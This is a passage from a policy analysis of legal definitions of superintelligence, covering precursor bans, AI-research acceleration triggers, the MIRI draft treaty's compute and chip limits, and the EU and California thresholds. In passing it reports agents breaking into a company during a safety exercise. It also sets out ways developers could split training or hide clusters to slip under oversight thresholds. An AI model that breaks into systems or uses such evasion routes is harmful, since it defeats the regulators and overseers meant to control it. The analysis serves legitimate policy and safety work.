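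The words "could lead to" might close this gap if a court treats the six characteristics as examples rather than a complete list. The ability to choose good experiments could lead to superintelligence even in a model that cannot write code. But so could a good memory or almost anything else that makes an AI useful. A court applying a criminal ban would probably look for a narrower meaning.

Even the listed characteristics are broad. In a press release quoted by Reason, the sponsors wrote that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories develop today. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs.

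Such breadth makes decomposition harder. If a superintelligence needs a strong general model as its orchestrator, as the experiments so far suggest, that model would probably have at least one of the precursors. The ban would then cover the model before anyone connected it to specialised components. A developer could avoid the ban only if much weaker components were enough to build a superintelligence.

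### Must the law wait for a catastrophe?

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Its author, a lawyer, argues that a rule defined by its final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. He or she recommends banning measurable precursors instead, and offers three only as examples: an AI's ability to replicate by itself, to acquire resources on a large scale or to deceive systematically.

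The post takes nuclear arms control as its model. It cites limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium amounts to plan inspections, and the missile figure comes from a voluntary export agreement, so most of these figures are not treaty bans. But the export agreement shows how a rule can deal with parts, because it separately lists rocket stages, engines and guidance equipment.

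Plutonium is also much easier to measure than deception, and its quantities add up in a way that capabilities do not. Banning precursors solves the timing problem, but a developer can still divide a precursor among components.

The objection is also weaker than it first seems, because a system that "could lead to" extinction has a dangerous capacity that an assessor can look for before anyone uses it. Firearms law similarly covers weapons that have never been fired. The real weakness of such a definition is that people may disagree about what could cause extinction until it is too late. When a commenter pointed out that most proposed AGI bans use computing power or chips, the author conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and said it was mainly about how campaigners talk.

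Precise lists also have problems. Another commenter cited the 1994 U.S. ban on "assault weapons", much of which concerned a gun's appearance. Some hunting rifles that remained legal were more powerful than the banned guns. The commenter wanted governments to publish a long list of forbidden activities and also forbid any new way of building superintelligence. The author replied that company lawyers would look for a way around any law.

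A law can combine a list with a general rule, as drink-driving law does. In most American states, a driver with 0.08% alcohol in the blood is guilty without proof of bad driving, and a driver below that level can still be guilty if visibly impaired. An AI law could similarly ban listed precursors and let a regulator stop anything else that has the forbidden capacity.

### Testing a capacity before anyone uses it

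An assessor can't test whether AI could disempower humanity by letting it try, so the practical alternative is to test steps along the way, such as breaking into a mock company, copying itself to new computers, raising money or persuading volunteers. For each test, the assessor has to decide which components to connect, how many copies to run and how long to let them work, even if the definition doesn't mention a unit of assessment. Passing each test separately wouldn't prove that the AI could complete all the steps in one campaign.

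An effects-based definition still makes the assessor's job easier. An assessor testing for the power to shut down an electricity grid can start with components relevant to hacking and power stations, and ignore most of the rest. The assessor can also connect products from several companies without first proving that they are one system. Real events count as evidence too. The Hugging Face attack showed that a group of agents could break into a company, whether or not the group counted as one system.

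That attack began during a safety exercise, which shows that a realistic test of what a large group can do may itself cause the harm the law is supposed to prevent.

### Faster AI research as a trigger

A law could measure how quickly AI improves AI, which would not require staging a catastrophe. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, making progress much faster and perhaps too fast for society to prepare. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June 2026 warning that a breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model able to escape human control entirely.

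METR has already tried to measure such a change. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. One can make such an estimate without deciding whether Anthropic's agents are one system or thousands.

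Unlike the disempowerment limb, this trigger gives an inspector an obvious place to look. The inspector can examine one laboratory's staff, computers and logs to estimate how much AI speeds up its research. But the inspector has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more chips or better staff, and may need months of results to detect a change. A laboratory could also make its progress look slower by delaying tests of its best models. The law would also need a figure, because the bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves unclear whether doubling the pace is enough.

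In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. The proposal depends on comparing models, so it matters how a developer divides its models and their improvements.

Suppose a law defined "much stronger" as scoring at least 50% higher on an agreed measure. If a laboratory made three models in a row, each scoring 20% higher than the last, none would trigger a wait when compared with its predecessor. Yet the third would score 73% higher than the model the laboratory started with (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Drafters could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait, or with the model in use when the law took effect.

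A laboratory could also replace its research model with two models, a planner and a programmer, neither stronger than the old one. A rule that compared models one at a time would require no wait, even if the pair did research twice as fast. It would also require no wait if the laboratory kept its old model and wrote a much better scaffold. To cover both cases, the wait would have to begin when the laboratory's AI tools as a whole became much more useful for research.

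The law would also have to limit what counts as "helps". According to Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so a law couldn't sensibly start a waiting period whenever any AI helped. It could let a laboratory keep using its older tools and bar only the new ones from research. Logs would record which model had written what. The rule would also have to cover other companies, or a laboratory could give its new model to an affiliate and get the finished research back.

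Mistakes do less harm under a waiting period than under a ban. If someone wrongly decides that a set of components is much stronger, the mistake delays a project by two or three months, but nobody goes to prison. Legislators could therefore accept a broader and less precise trigger than they could in a criminal definition of superintelligence.

### When many companies cause one effect

Under a law that measures only an effect, regulators may find that the effect has occurred but that no single company caused it. The Clean Air Act has addressed this problem for decades. Authorities issue permits to individual factories and also set limits on pollution in the outdoor air. A region can exceed those limits even if every factory complies with its permit. States must then write plans that turn the regional limit into duties for particular polluters.

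An AI regulator could do the same if hundreds of companies' agents together accelerated research past some limit. It might reduce the computing power available to each company, or require the market's operator to slow down certain kinds of work. This would take longer than ordering one company to stop, but the regulator would not have to treat any one company as if it had developed the whole system.

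Criminal punishment fits such cases badly. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. The heroin dealer faced at least 20 years in prison under a law that applies when death "results from" the drug sold. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show the man would have lived without the heroin, unless it would have killed him by itself. Showing that it contributed to his death was not enough. If a hundred companies each supplied a hundredth of a forbidden effect, every company could say that the effect would have happened anyway.

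Drafters can write "contributes to" instead, but the law might then cover suppliers whose contribution was trivial. The precursor ban punishes people for what they develop, hold, pay for or deploy, rather than for what results. According to Reason, the ban's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. An investor who ignored clear warnings might therefore be liable, but only if someone could identify a system with a listed characteristic.

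### Are large organisations already superintelligent?

A definition based only on effects may also cover things that are mostly human. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His examples, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, include corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no individual can.

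Weyl also described the Japanese system of *kaizen*, in which factories gave workers selected information about the wider production process so that they could improve their own part of it. No worker had to understand everything that went into making a car. Like a collective of AI agents, the factory could do far more than any of its members.

Weyl was criticising how engineers think about AI, not proposing a legal test. But a ban on anything that outperforms any individual across most domains would cover many governments and large companies. Limiting the ban to AI would only partly solve this, because people in such organisations increasingly use AI in their work. If the law exempted every arrangement that included people, a developer could evade the ban by hiring a clerk to approve each of the system's decisions. Without any exemption, the ban might cover an ordinary engineering firm because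 its staff use a chatbot.

An assessor could compare what an organisation achieves with and without its AI. If the staff could produce the same effect with ordinary software, the AI is not responsible for it. If they could not, the assessor could ask whether other people of ordinary competence could produce it using the AI. If so, the unusual ability probably comes from the AI, even if a clerk approves everything it does. Nobody could run this experiment on a whole company, but it might work for one project.

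Weyl would probably object to any rule that encouraged companies to remove people from their systems. Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from human beings, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. An exemption for real human control might therefore be worthwhile, as long as the people could understand the system's decisions and reject them.

In the Ardley example, the code-rewriting tool can modify its own functions, so the precursor ban would cover it even on its own. A definition based on capacity could cover the customer's assembled system without counting its products. But the disempowerment limb would not apply if that system could not disempower humanity, even though it outperforms people in most domains.

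## Do limits on computing power avoid the problem?

A law that tests what AI can do, or what effects it could have, requires someone to examine a system and judge it. A limit on computing power only requires counting the operations used in training. If training a superintelligence takes an enormous number of operations, a government can forbid any training run above a certain size without deciding whether the resulting model would be superintelligent. Officials can also apply the limit before training starts, when there is no model to test.

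Splitting up a system should help a developer less under a limit on computing power, because operations can be added up and capabilities can't. But someone still has to decide which runs to count together.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty based on this idea. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. They would prefer to base the limits on what a trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

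The draft defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors would rarely need this definition, because the coalition assumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's numerical limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence.

| Limit | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | No training run may exceed it |
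| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | No post-training run may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Larger runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). It defines post-training as any training run after a model's first large one, and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The draft needs the second part of this definition because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could not take those models away, but it could limit how much anyone improved them.

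A developer whose training run used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could demand copies of the model and pause the run. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medicine.

### Counting chips

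The draft backs up its training limits with a limit on chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden one would take years.

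The definition of a cluster is an aggregation clause. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Two sets of ten H100s in different cities are therefore one cluster if they train a model together, even over a slow connection.

An anti-evasion clause also forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape the rule, and forbids anyone to rotate small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Both clauses are easier to apply to chips than to capabilities, because an inspector who finds two sets of ten chips knows there are twenty.

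To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of jobs to check that the operator had described them truthfully. They could also slow the connections between chips. This would prevent training but still allow models to run, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections.

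If a country suspected a secret project elsewhere, it could request an inspection. Once the coalition's council agreed, the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

The draft's articles contain no rule for adding up the computation used in successive training runs. The limits apply to "any training run" and "any post-training run", so a developer could argue that ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² operations are legal, although they total 9 × 10²³. The coalition could answer that a planned series of runs is a single "computational process". It could also refuse to approve the second run, since each run is large enough to need approval. Runs below 10²² operations need no approval, however many a developer carries out. The draft leaves many details to annexes, and a rule for adding up runs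 could go there.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues don't expect limits on computing power to stay effective on their own. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train a dangerous model. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. A kind of AI that needed few chips would make the limits useless.

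The draft therefore restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This includes research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would let someone build a superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them.

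The research rules require the kind of judgement that the numerical limits were meant to avoid. An official has to decide whether a new training method is a step towards superintelligence, which is hard without some idea of what a superintelligence is. The draft also encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and materials science, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A developer could build a dozen narrow expert models as research of this kind, and might get permission to exceed 10²⁴ operations for some of them. To prevent this, the technical body would have to consider what the models could do together.

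Scher and colleagues list other ways the agreement could fail. Countries might stay outside it, or join and run secret projects. Smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New methods might make much better use of inference or fine-tuning. Governments might also act too late. If someone has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors have to control its use as well as new training, which is harder and more intrusive.

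The last of these problems has become more serious since August 2025, when they judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. By November 2026, METR had attributed most of an acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI in research. A coalition that adopted the draft now would have to monitor what the permitted models were being used for.

### Dividing a training budget

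Two laws in force add up computation over a model's life. The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ operations to the "cumulative" computation used in training. According to the Act's preamble, this includes computation for work intended to improve the model before deployment, such as the first large training run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The European Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

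A developer can divide a training budget in at least five ways. The entries below follow from the wording of the two laws, and no court has yet ruled on the uncertain ones.

| Method | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model in several smaller runs | Adds the runs together | Adds the runs together |
| Train several copies separately, then merge them | Probably adds them together | Unclear |
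| Distillation: train a small model on a larger one's answers | Counts generating the answers, and perhaps more | Probably counts only the small model's training |
| Spread one run over several sites | Counts all the sites | Counts all the sites |
| Train less and use more inference | Does not count customers' use | Does not count customers' use |

**Merging** works because copies of one model stay similar enough to combine. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, makes five copies, trains each in a different field with another 2 × 10²⁵, and then averages their weights. Each copy has used 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. The merged model contains the results of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, counting the shared first run once. Merging probably counts as a material modification under SB 53, but the text refers to changes to "a preceding foundation model",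 in the singular, so a lawyer could argue that the work on the other four copies belongs to four other models. If the developer instead keeps the copies separate and uses a program to send each question to the right one, neither law adds their training together.

**Distillation** lets a small model acquire much of what a larger one learned, with a fraction of the computing power. Under a ban, developers would need a larger model that is legal to use, such as one trained earlier or in another country. The MIRI draft leaves dozens available. Its inspectors could see the training data for any run above 10²² operations, so they could recognise answers copied from a larger model and refuse permission, but smaller runs would escape inspection. A stricter law could count some of the larger model's training computation towards the smaller model's total, but it would then have to cover the many ordinary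 products trained partly on text written by other AI.

**Training over several sites** is mainly a problem of detection. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites average their changes. Suppose someone hides 100 sets of 16 H100s in different buildings, for about $50 million. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, these 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, though slow connections would make it take considerably longer. The draft treats all the sites together as one illegal cluster. But its authors think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they allow two years for locating the smallest clusters the draft covers.

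Nearly all of these rules leave out inference, which is the running of a trained model. Yet *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents' measured capability rises when testers let them use more computation. S. 2938, in the U.S. Congress, includes running a model in its definition of computing power, but its threshold counts only what a system "was trained using". The MIRI draft monitors every large cluster, whatever the chips are doing, but allows operators to run existing models. A data centre could legally run thousands of copies of an existing model on one problem if its inspectors saw no forbidden research.

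### Ten times less computation in 15 months

The thresholds in the two American bills differ by a factor of ten. S. 2938 applies above 10²⁶ operations. Stan reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of AI was fully staffed and had clear rules.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some of the most capable models anywhere, had used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outsiders had generally guessed too high. S. 2938 would therefore place no duties on Anthropic for most of its 2026 models.

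backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post written the next day, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models, such as Claude Fable, to have used more. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that a 10²⁶ threshold misses everything important. backslashN's worry is that international agreements rely on finding large clusters, and that smaller clusters may already be enough to train dangerous models.

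Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion about domestic law. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Any compute threshold has the awkward feature that the most skilled developer can build the strongest model below it.

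Any fixed threshold also weakens as methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and estimate how quickly developers were learning to reach a given level with less computation. Their estimate was a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time needed for a tenfold gain is

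log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or a little over 15 months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in December 2026 would take 10²⁵ by about March 2028. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, the same change would take 25 months.

The MIRI limits would also become less effective over time if the research restrictions failed. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²² in about 31 months. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week without approval.

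These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and efficiency may improve faster for some abilities than others. The rate could also change, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research.

A legislature can lower the threshold, but the speed of the procedure matters when a 15-month delay makes a tenfold difference. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's council approves it.

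Cheaper chips and larger budgets also push more models over any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce their workload but also exempt more of the efficient models that concern McCandlish.

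Laboratories could limit a measure of the trained model instead. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A developer could not escape such a limit by using a more efficient training method, because loss depends on the result of training, not on the computing power used. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. It is also a property of a single model, so each model in a group could stay within the limit.

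### A filter or a ban?

Compute thresholds are most defensible when used only to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the regulator, and tests of the model would then help determine which precautions it needed. The EU's system is broadly similar. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

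As with a waiting period, a mistake only delays the developer, so a regulator can reasonably set a low threshold. Developers can also estimate how much computing power they will use before they start. Although efficiency has improved quickly, a company still needs a great many chips to build a leading model, so a regulator that knows who has the chips knows roughly which companies to check.

The main objection to a computing threshold is that a composite system may contain no model above it. Lowering the threshold only brings in more separate models, and the regulator could examine every one of them without learning what they can do together. The objection matters less if a superintelligence needs a strong general orchestrator, because training one would probably take enough computation to attract attention. But the Claude figures suggest that training such a model may already take less computation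 than the American thresholds.

A drafter could make the compute threshold harder to avoid by counting all the training that a company and its affiliates do in a year. A developer would then gain nothing by training five models instead of one, and the regulator would not have to decide which models belong to the same system. The rule would also cover large companies that train only harmless models, which is tolerable if the law only requires notice, but not if it bans the training. Unrelated companies could still each stay below the threshold.

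A government has to do much more if it uses a compute limit as a ban. The limit has to be low enough that nothing trained below it is dangerous, even in combination, and stay low enough as methods improve. Scher and colleagues conclude that this requires worldwide control of chips and restrictions on research. S. 2938 has neither, and a legislature that adopted a number from their draft without the rest would be relying on a limit that they expect to fail.

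In the Ardley example, the fourteen training runs total more than 10²⁶ operations, so at least one must have used more than 7 × 10²⁴. The MIRI limit would forbid that run unless Ardley had an exemption, but the Sanders and Casar pause, with its threshold of 10²⁵, might not cover any of them. The customer's few hundred lines of code involve no training, so no training threshold applies to the step that joins the products.
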